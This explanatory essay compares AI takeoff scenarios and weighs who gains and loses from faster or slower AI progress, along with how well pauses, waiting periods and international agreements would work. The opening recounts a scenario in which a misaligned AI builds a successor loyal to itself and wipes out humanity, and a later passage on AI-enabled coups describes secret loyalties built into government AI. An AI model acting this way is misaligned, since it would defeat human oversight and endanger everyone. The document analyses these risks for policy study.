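In the race ending, they keep using the model. It builds a successor that is loyal to it, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, they shut the model down, bring in outside researchers and build safer systems. The US government moves most of the chips owned by OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain, and later makes a deal with China. Humanity survives, though a small group of people controls the most powerful AI.

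The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and limit both AI progress and robot production. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Critics object that the plan lets computing power build up during the delay.

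Even this slowed-down future would bring enormous change. According to a footnote quoted by one reader, who corrected an apparent typo, the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s. This works out to 70 percent a year, or 20 times the growth rate that economists expect for the US in their rapid scenario. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares the gains, so the average person also becomes about 200 times richer. People who compare "slow" and "rapid" futures from different sources could therefore misjudge which one involves faster change.

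The British government wrote its scenarios to help officials test policies. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) varies six factors: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. An earlier version had five factors with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that they found most diverse and informative. The new version updates these five:

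- *Slow Burn:* progress slows, few organizations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms.
- *Open Frontier:* progress slows, but AI spreads widely and security measures struggle to contain many harms.
- *Augmented Growth:* progress continues, workers adapt, and the economy booms.
- *Transformation Economy:* progress continues, but many people lose their jobs and most profits go abroad.
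- *Take-Off:* progress accelerates, companies race, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

The table compares how the three sets of writers built their scenarios.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* | *AI Scenarios 2030* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prediction | Recommendation | Testing policies |
| Where the paths branch | A committee's decision in October 2027 | US and Chinese action before 2030 | No single event |
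| What differs besides speed | Safety work, control of chips, relations with China | International agreement, robot production, sharing of wealth | Access, security, adoption, jobs, cooperation |
| How the writers rate outcomes | No scores, but one ending is extinction | Estimates of economic growth, but no overall score | Five-point scales for the six factors, but no overall score or probabilities |

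### How scenarios can mislead

None of these scenarios isolates the effect of speed. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only a few months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. Most of the difference in outcome comes from what people do in those months and from their success in doing it. In *AI 2040*, the world gets ten more years, but it also has US and Chinese governments that can cooperate for a decade, and that ability would probably make AI safer at any speed.

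The British scenarios come closer to separating the effect of speed from other factors, because two of them share a slow trajectory and another two share a middle one. Comparing *Slow Burn* with *Open Frontier* shows how much outcomes can vary when progress is equally slow. But only one scenario has accelerating progress, and it also has poor security and little cooperation. A reader might conclude that fast progress is always dangerous only because the set includes no fast and well-governed future. Adding one would easily improve the set.

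Scenario writers also choose how each story ends. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers solve the alignment problem within months. If they had failed, the slowdown could have ended as badly as the race ending. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is so easy that even the race goes well, a 30 percent chance that it takes a few extra months, and a 50 percent chance that it takes longer than that. The slowdown then raises the chance of survival from 20 to 50 percent. Taken literally, the two endings would imply an increase from zero to 100 percent.

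Vivid details make a story easier to believe even though, as Levy warned, each one makes it less likely to come true. Dates are especially easy to misread. *AI 2027* was a modal forecast, so it gave the most likely time for events rather than the median, the date by which they are 50 percent likely to have happened. For example, someone might give advanced AI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030 and less in each later year. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030, but there is an 80 percent chance that advanced AI does not arrive in 2027.

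### What detail is good for

The best argument for detailed scenarios is that they expose problems a general plan can hide. The AI Futures Project calls this use *scenario scrutiny*. A policy's supporter tries to write a plausible, step-by-step story in which people adopt the policy and the world ends up better. If the story works only when people ignore their own interests or events happen in an impossible order, the policy needs to change.

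The proposal that companies should pause once their AI becomes dangerous needs inspectors who are already in place and a rule that covers rivals. Suppose a company's own tests find a dangerous ability in March, and a rival reaches the same ability in April. The law doesn't require the company to tell anyone until June, and the government then needs two months to send inspectors. In Gan's model, half of all capability gains come in the last three months of the takeoff, so the inspectors might arrive after the takeoff is over.

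Scenario scrutiny is better at finding flaws than at showing that a plan will succeed, because a writer who likes a policy can always assume cooperative rivals and competent inspectors. It would help to have a sceptic write the rivals' moves and to ask forecasters how likely each important step is. Planners should also work out what happens if an agreement on a ten-year delay collapses in year four.

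Detail also makes it possible to check a forecast, which nobody could do with a prediction that AI would "transform society." *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

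Readers can also find gaps in a written scenario. One commenter on *AI 2040* praised it for explaining how each event leads to the next, but pointed out that the plan seems to require US political leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The commenter also asked why a government so worried about superintelligence would leave it to private companies instead of taking them over. A plan that only called for international cooperation to slow AI down would depend on the same political assumptions, but they would be much harder to notice.

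## Working out who gains and who loses at each speed

Most of the models and forecasts so far describe an average person. In *AI 2040*, for example, average income would be just as high without the Citizen's Dividend, which shares the gains, but most of the money might go to the people who own the chips and robots.

To see what an average hides, we can split the population into groups and add up the results:

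total change = sum of (group's share of the population × average change in the group)

Suppose one faster path makes everyone better off by 1, and another makes a tenth of people better off by 28 and everyone else worse off by 2. The average gain is 1 on both paths, since 0.1 × 28 − 0.9 × 2 = 1, but nine people in ten lose on the second.

The most useful groups to compare are those that speed affects differently, such as the old and the young, or workers and owners. Analysts should choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who divides a population finely enough will find a group that loses.

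### Age, health and poverty

Bostrom's launch-date model gives everyone the same death rate, but he points out that the best date differs from person to person. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch, because they are less likely to survive a long wait and have less to lose if the launch goes wrong.

The table applies his formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming that safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year.

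| Average years left without superintelligence | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 years |
| 20 | 0 | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 4.0 years | 12.7 years |

The real differences are probably larger, because the formula spreads a person's risk of death evenly over their life. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.7 percent chance of dying during a ten-year wait, while someone with a 10 percent yearly death rate has a 63 percent chance.

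Prioritarian weighting favours the worse off, so it moves the best date towards the date the old and sick prefer. Suppose half the population has 10 years left, the other half has 60, and the risk today is 50 percent. A delay of 4.2 years gives the most total years of life. If each year counts double for the half with less time left, the best delay falls to 2.4 years.

This argument assumes that people with few years left are worse off. The alternative "full cup" view holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. On this view, the young are worse off than the old, because they haven't had their 70 years and might never get them.

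Suppose a 20-year-old has an 85 percent chance of reaching 70 without superintelligence and a 97 percent chance after a successful launch. If the launch has a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, the chance of reaching 70 with a launch falls to 78 percent. On this measure, the launch helps the 20-year-old only if the risk is below about 12 percent. An 80-year-old has already passed 70 and has little at stake except a better quality of life.

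Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but someone can accept that and still think a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to reach 70 than an 80-year-old has to reach 130.

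People also care about their relatives. Some grandparents would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while some grandchildren would want an earlier one for their grandparents. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

The argument about poverty depends on who gets the treatments. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor, but Bostrom says it doesn't close it. He therefore expects poor people to gain more from an early launch. But his model gives everyone the treatments at once. Combination drugs for HIV became standard in rich countries in 1996, while few patients in sub-Saharan Africa got them before 2004.

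We can add unequal access to the formula. Suppose the risk is 20 percent, a person has 40 years left, and the treatment offers 1,400 years of life. The best delay is then 0.7 years for someone sure to get the treatment, 2.8 years for someone with a 10 percent chance, and 13.4 years for someone with a 1 percent chance. If the treatment offers only 100 years, the best delay is 5.2 years with certain access and 19.7 years with a 10 percent chance. Poor people therefore have a reason to prefer speed only if the treatment offers a very large number of years or they can expect to receive it.

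### Workers who need new jobs

Faster automation can harm workers even if the same number of jobs disappear in the end. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that eventually automates 35 percent of work and has already completed a tenth of that change. Displaced workers have to retrain, but instructors and training places are limited. In the main scenario, the economy can move at most 2.6 percent of the workforce into new jobs each year.

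Without a queue, retraining takes about nine and a half months on average. When companies automate faster than the system can retrain people, workers wait longer in the queue. More of those who finish also enter their new occupations at the same time, which lowers wages there for a while. Some workers decide retraining isn't worth it and go on disability benefits or retire.

| | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
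|---|---|---|
| Time to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Workers displaced in the peak year, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8% | 26% |
| The same people as a share of the whole workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |

Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner. Levy Yeyati finds that faster adoption is worthwhile overall if full adoption would raise labour productivity by at least another 7.2 percent. Estimates based on OECD work run from about 4 to 9 percent, so faster adoption could produce a net gain or a net loss. Levy Yeyati counts a dollar lost by a displaced worker the same as a dollar gained by anyone else, so a prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who are worse off, would require a larger productivity gain.

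The threshold falls to 3.8 percent if AI eventually automates 25 percent of work instead of 35. It falls to 3.4 percent if the economy can retrain twice as many people a year, so adding training places is a serious alternative to slowing adoption. Nobody has measured how many workers an economy can retrain, so the jump from 8 to 26 percent is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect would be.

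Companies have little reason to take the queue into account when they automate jobs, because they don't pay for the delays that displaced workers cause other people. At the peak of the slower path, each additional displaced worker delays others enough to cost them a combined 1.29 years of average earnings.

### Taxing automation or slowing the technology

Displaced workers often earn little for a few years and then partly recover. They would like to borrow against their later income, but banks rarely lend to people without jobs. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that companies automate too quickly because they weigh profits over time using the market interest rate, while displaced workers who can't borrow need money now much more than later.

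In their model of the US economy, the best policy is a temporary tax on automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. It lengthens the half-life of the transition, the time needed to complete half of it, from 16 to 22 years. The gains and losses, as percentages of lifetime consumption, are:

- workers in automated occupations: +0.80
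- other workers: −0.19
- new generations: −0.08
- society as a whole: +0.20

The total is positive, but two of the three groups would have reason to oppose the tax. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put the welfare gain at 4 percent.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies the automation of routine jobs in the US since 1985. They estimate that the affected workers' incomes fell by 12 percent by 2000 and recovered by 2025. Only about 2.7 percent of these workers moved to unaffected jobs each year, so roughly three-quarters had not moved after a decade. The best tax on automation would have been 7.5 to 10 percent in the first ten years, falling to about 1 percent no earlier than 2020, and would have eliminated the affected workers' losses.

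But they find no overall benefit from slower technological progress, even if the government doesn't tax automation. An invented example shows how slower progress differs from a tax. A machine can do a $100 job for $99 at one company and for $50 at another. A $5 tax on each machine stops the first company from automating, which wastes $1. The second company automates anyway and pays $5, which the government can give to displaced workers. If slower progress instead makes each machine $5 more expensive to build, the first company still keeps its worker, but the second company's $5 goes to extra parts and labour. Slower progress therefore protects the same job as the tax but wastes $6 instead of $1.

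Concern for displaced workers is therefore a better argument for slowing adoption than for delaying the arrival of advanced AI. The case for a later arrival has to rest mainly on other grounds, such as safety. However, both papers assume that displaced workers can eventually find work that machines don't do.

### Wages when machines can do everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat wages as depending on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Automation pushes workers into the tasks that only people can still do, which lowers their pay. Investment in machines and buildings makes human work relatively scarce, which raises pay.

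If some tasks always remain for people, wages grow fastest when the transition happens at a moderate speed. The table shows the long-run results using the paper's illustrative numbers.

| Share of remaining human-only tasks automated each year | Yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 18% | 0% |
| More than 18% | Wages collapse, then stagnate |

Wage growth of 18 percent a year is hard to believe, but the pattern makes sense. Below the best speed, faster automation makes workers richer because the economy has plenty of capital to put to use. Above that speed, investment can't keep up with automation, so workers gain less.

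If AI can eventually do every task, wages in the model collapse at either speed. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Slower automation gives workers more years of good pay, during which they could save. In another version of the model, AI also speeds up research, and the resulting growth eventually raises wages again.

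A government could keep wages rising by permanently reserving some tasks for people. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would wait until year 14 to hold back automation. The economy would lose little output at first, but Korinek and Suh find that it would eventually lose almost all of its potential output. Giving workers a share of the machines would be far cheaper. At present, as Beraja and Zorzi note, the wealthiest tenth of US households own almost all company shares, so most people would have little income to replace their wages.

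### Paying people instead of waiting

If faster AI makes the economy much richer, a government could tax the winners and pay the losers. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated how much this might take. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares three US scenarios with a world without AI. The paper defines cognitive jobs as those in management, the professions, sales and offices, which employ 62 percent of workers.

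| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| All wages combined | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wages from cognitive jobs | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to owners. Electricians, carers and others outside cognitive jobs gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. The government could restore cognitive workers' incomes by paying them about 9 percent of GDP, which is close to what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent richer overall.

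Speed explains only part of the differences between the columns. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI mostly replaces people instead of assisting them, that it creates no new tasks for them, and that they struggle to change occupations.

One of the paper's tests is relevant to speed because it varies how strongly investment responds to the demand for new capital. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9 percent lower than without AI if investment responds weakly and 30 percent higher if it responds fully. Data centres and power plants take time to build, so spreading the same automation over more years would give investment more time to respond and should leave workers with a larger share of the gains.

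The extra growth would also give governments more to spend. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that such growth would allow policies "unimaginable today". Lehr and Restrepo accept that, in principle, a government that could identify everyone who loses and pay them directly would have no reason to tax automation.

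Governments have been bad at this. The US has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income workers lost to Chinese competition. Officials struggle to tell who lost a job because of trade and who would have lost it anyway. AI will make this harder because it affects so many occupations at once.

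*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes raising money by taxing companies that automate. Laid-off workers spend less everywhere, so a company that cuts jobs also reduces its rivals' sales. If ten equal companies share a market, each bears only a tenth of the lost sales it causes, and a tax could charge it for the other nine-tenths. Returning the revenue to companies would leave the workers uncompensated, but generous payments to workers might discourage them from retraining. The paper therefore suggests paying workers in the short run and training them over the longer run.

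Transfers can also fall short if AI replaces many people without doing their work much better. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but keeping cognitive workers' incomes at their old level would take 84 percent of the gain.

In the extreme scenario, by contrast, there is plenty of money, but governments might not pay it out in time. A law that automatically increases support when unemployment rises would help at any speed. Without one, a faster transition creates more wealth to share but gives legislatures less time to agree on sharing it.

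### Countries that adopt late

Rich countries have adopted AI first. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's population, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. One company's data may not be representative, but a Microsoft report from January 2026 found a similar pattern across AI products. In the second half of 2025, 24.7 percent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months.

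Slower progress at the frontier would narrow the gap between the leaders and countries that get models later, at least in the length of task their models can handle. Suppose a country gets each new model a year after the leaders do. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, the leaders' models can handle tasks ten times as long as the country's models can. If it doubles every 7.2 months, they can handle tasks only 3.2 times as long.

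The country catches up even though its own models improve more slowly over the next two years than they otherwise would have. If it mainly fears military or commercial domination, it is still better off, because relative strength matters more there. But its patients and students lose out, since they benefit from how good the local AI is, regardless of how it compares with California's.

The delay before a country gets new models can also change. Governments could shorten it by using a slowdown to extend electricity and internet access. If they instead slow AI by restricting chip exports or access to the strongest models, the delay might grow from one year to two. In the example, the leaders would again be ahead by a factor of ten, and the late adopters would also have worse AI.

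### Who ends up in control

The same arithmetic applies to rival companies and states. If AI capability doubles every year, a leader three months ahead is 19 percent more capable than its closest rival. If capability doubles every month, the same leader is eight times as capable. A fast takeoff could therefore turn a small head start into a decisive one before anyone else can react.

AI could also remove a check on dictators, which is that the soldiers and officials they depend on can refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and two colleagues warn that a leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey only the leader. They also warn that developers could build secret loyalties into systems used by the army or government, and that a few people might have sole access to the most powerful models. A slower takeoff gives courts, legislatures and rival companies more time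 to notice such plans and obtain comparable systems.

Slowing AI down also requires power, because someone has to monitor the chips, inspect the companies and decide who can train large models. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, pooling chips in one company leaves a small group in charge. Expensive licences could also concentrate power, though to a lesser degree, by driving out small companies.

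A slowdown protects people from concentrated power only if its designers also limit the power of those who run it. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20 percent chance of leaving one small group in control of nearly everything. A slower one cuts this to 12 percent but adds a 10 percent chance that the body enforcing the slowdown seizes control itself. The total risk is then 1 − 0.88 × 0.9 = 20.8 percent, slightly higher than with the fast takeoff. If several countries share the enforcement and this reduces the second risk to 3 percent, the total falls to 14.6 percent.

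People could also lose control without a coup or a sudden jump in capability. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025):

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another. Anyone who refuses to use it falls behind competitors.
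3. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to respond to what people want. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, has less to fear from a general strike.
4. The changes reinforce each other. Companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the process.

This can happen without any AI system planning a takeover. A slow transition doesn't prevent it, and might make it harder to notice because no single year looks like an emergency. In the wage models, human labour eventually loses most of its value whether full automation takes five years or 20, which supports part of the argument.

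The third step is the weakest. Pensioners don't work, but they vote and do well in many democracies. Norway gets a large share of its wealth from oil and remains highly democratic, although it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped to create them, at least for a while. The extra time in a slow transition is valuable if people use it to secure those rights, for example by spreading ownership of AI and keeping human control over the police and army, but otherwise the slow transition only postpones their loss.

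### When the total and the groups disagree

The table compares a faster transition with a slower one, using invented numbers for wellbeing. Each person belongs to one group. The young and healthy lose from the faster transition because they face a higher risk of catastrophe and would probably have lived to see the cures under the slower one.

| Group | Share of people | Change per person | Contribution to total | If the ill count double | If office workers count double |
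|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old or seriously ill | 10% | +12 | +1.20 | +2.40 | +1.20 |
| Owners of capital | 10% | +10 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Workers whose jobs AI can't do | 20% | +2 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Office workers | 25% | −4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Other young and healthy people | 35% | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **+0.55** | **+1.75** | **−0.45** |

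The faster transition has the higher total, but 60 percent of people lose from it. Which transition prioritarian weighting favors depends on whether the ill or the displaced office workers count as worse off.

The winners gain 2.60 in total and the losers lose 2.05, but transfers couldn't compensate all the losers. Nearly half of the gain is extra years of life for the old and ill, which they can't hand over. Owners and other workers gain 1.40, enough to compensate office workers for their loss of 1.00 but not the young for their loss of 1.05 as well. The young lose safety, and they might not accept money for it.

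## Checking what a real slowdown would change

Most of these comparisons imagine a slower transition in which little else changes. In practice, a government or company can only take a particular action, such as delaying a training run, capping research or signing a treaty. That action may delay dangerous AI much less than its supporters expect, or only in one country. To evaluate it, we need to know how much delay it causes, at what stage of AI development, and for whom.

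### Nominal and effective delay

An action's *nominal delay* is how long it holds up the activity it targets. Its *effective delay* is how much later a given capability arrives as a result.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January, a nominal delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

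Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates a much shorter effective delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, which is about 6 percent of six weeks. Lifland thinks the model's figure is a slight underestimate.

The gap is so large because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff can still improve their methods and get more out of existing models, and they can use what they learn when pretraining starts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on how well models predict text, which mostly reflects pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal.

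A waiting period can also delay progress by more than its own length. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research, so the next four models take eight, four, two and one months to build, or 15 months in total. With a two-month wait, researchers spend the first two months of work on each of the last three models using the older model at half the speed, which loses them a month each time. The four models then take 18 months, so a two-month wait causes a three-month delay.

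The table compares estimates for several actions. The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Action | Estimated effective delay |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 37 days for superintelligence |
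| Wait 60 days | 126 days for superintelligence |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Limit capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year for the period of very rapid, AI-driven progress |

Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. But if the model is roughly right, waiting periods of this length won't provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, though a strict limit on research computing might.

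Anthropic's decision can still be useful even if the effective delay is short. At Gan's fitted rate of safety progress, two and a half extra days of research would remove only about 0.7 percent of later hazard. Better security could reduce the hazard much more if it prevented someone from stealing the model. The decision should therefore be judged mainly by what Anthropic does to improve security and alignment during the six weeks.

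### Trading time now for time later

An overhang can offset much of a pause's benefit. If a lab in Gan's takeoff model stops capability research for a year at the start of an 18-month takeoff, it restarts with four times the computing power. I calculate from Gan's equations that the remaining takeoff would then last about 11.2 months. The lab would have 12 more months with its weakest systems but 6.8 fewer with stronger ones, so the most capable AI would arrive only 5.2 months later than without the pause.

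This is one reason some people want advanced AI to arrive early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument, which it attributes to OpenAI and Altman:

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a sudden one. Researchers can study powerful systems and use each generation to help align the next, while governments and the public have time to respond.
2. The takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon, because fewer unused chips will have accumulated. There are also only a few leading labs, mostly Western and unusually concerned about safety, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger group later on.
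3. Time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it.
4. It is therefore worth giving up some time before the takeoff to make the takeoff longer.

The argument succeeds only if

months gained later × value of a later month > months lost now × value of a month now

In the example from Gan's model, skipping the pause gives up 12 early months to keep 6.8 later ones. This is better only if a later month is worth at least 1.8 times as much as an early one. A commenter on the post suggested a similar ratio, trading six months now for three later. Another thought that time during the takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the pause the worse choice.

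The argument for an early arrival of advanced AI was stronger in 2023 than it is now. If Amodei is right that researchers can already learn a lot from current models, the present may be part of the valuable period that its advocates wanted to extend. Chinese developers are also closer to the frontier than they were then. If the takeoff has already begun, speeding up no longer trades less useful time for more useful time.

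Another commenter objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. They can make advanced AI arrive sooner and still get a sudden takeoff. Limiting chip production would avoid this problem more directly than speeding up AI to use the chips before they accumulate.

### Plan A and dry tinder

Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, restricts software progress but lets computing power grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the result to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures inside to study the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than before.

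Under the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast as without the plan if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

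These figures depend on the same relationship holding across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, which is a big assumption. If research speed instead grows with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, the explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, still leaving governments very little time to react.

Software adds to the problem because a country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try, so each would have more reason to fear that another would move first.

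The AI Futures Project's answer is deterrence. In its summary of Plan A, the world "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought describes it, the US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular permission from China to keep running. China would put its own data centres in Canada under similar conditions. If either side cheated, the other could cut off its chips and destroy its data centres.

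Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the cheater could have copied its new models elsewhere. The other country would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. If the US cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the US would destroy China's in return. Both countries would also need to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding. By then, that could mean destroying most of the economy, so China might prefer to race.

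An alternative is to stop adding computing capacity and let software improve slowly. This would leave less computing capacity available to drive a sudden acceleration, but software is easier to steal than chips, and the resulting models might reason in ways that people find harder to read. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later more easily than they could get rid of valuable data centres.

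The objection is more serious when the risk without Plan A is low. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 3 percent if the deal holds. If the risk without the plan is 10 percent and a broken deal raises it to 40 percent, the plan reduces risk only if the deal has more than about an 81 percent chance of holding. If the risk without the plan is 75 percent and a broken deal raises it to 90 percent, the deal needs only about a 17 percent chance of holding. Researchers could also develop better alignment methods in the years before a deal collapsed, which would make even a fast intelligence explosion less dangerous.

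### When rivals keep going

If one developer slows down, customers, researchers and investment may move to another. This *leakage* can cancel much of the delay. If the leader would reach a dangerous capability in month 10 and a rival in month 12, a six-month delay by the leader postpones the first such system by only two months.

But the rival may also slow down if it depends on copying the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It learns less as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower needs

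T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months to catch up, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the follower's initial progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research.

Suppose that the follower is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from copying. Then u = 4. If it had been keeping pace with the leader, catching up with a stopped leader takes

6 × (5/4) × ln(5) = 12.1 months

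or twice as long as the original lead. Without copying, it would take six months.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying and catches up after 12 months. Gan calculates the 81 percent from an assumed six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time rather than measuring it. With the simpler formula, a four-month lead and the same catch-up time would imply 94 percent copying, while an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent. The model shows that a leader might have longer before rivals catch up than its lead suggests, but evidence about how much rivals copy would make the argument much stronger.

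Some domestic rules could increase global risk. Gan finds that if a foreign rival keeps racing, both a monthly risk ceiling and a requirement to use older models for AI research make the leading country safer but the world less safe. Both rules delay the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up using AI that is very capable but less safe.

### Agreements with a clock

Gan then compares a race between two countries with a pause by one or both of them. In the main version, the danger ends as soon as either country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it can then protect everyone from other dangerous systems.

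| What the two countries do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

For a one-year pause, an agreement adds only two percentage points of safety to what the leader could achieve alone. Its main advantage is that the pause can last longer, because a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would be overtaken. If both countries keep the agreement, the gap between them doesn't change.

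However, an agreement becomes harder to enforce as chips accumulate. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would catch the follower in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

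To work out when cooperation stops being worthwhile, Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating without being stopped. If the other country catches a cheater in time, the result is an open race. Cheating is therefore no more attractive than cooperation if the probability of getting caught, q, satisfies

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so q has to be at least 32 percent. When the time available to respond gets shorter, inspectors need to work harder to reach that probability. The extra monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race.

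In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it makes an agreement unworkable from the start. If the countries also commit to matching safety research, the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Plan A's near-total pause in frontier development would last five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, better safety commitments or some other way to keep cooperation worthwhile for that long.

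The exact dates depend on invented national values and on assuming that overtaking the leader brings a decisive advantage. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause. The leader still finishes its takeoff first after restarting, so cheating is less of a threat if only finishing first matters.

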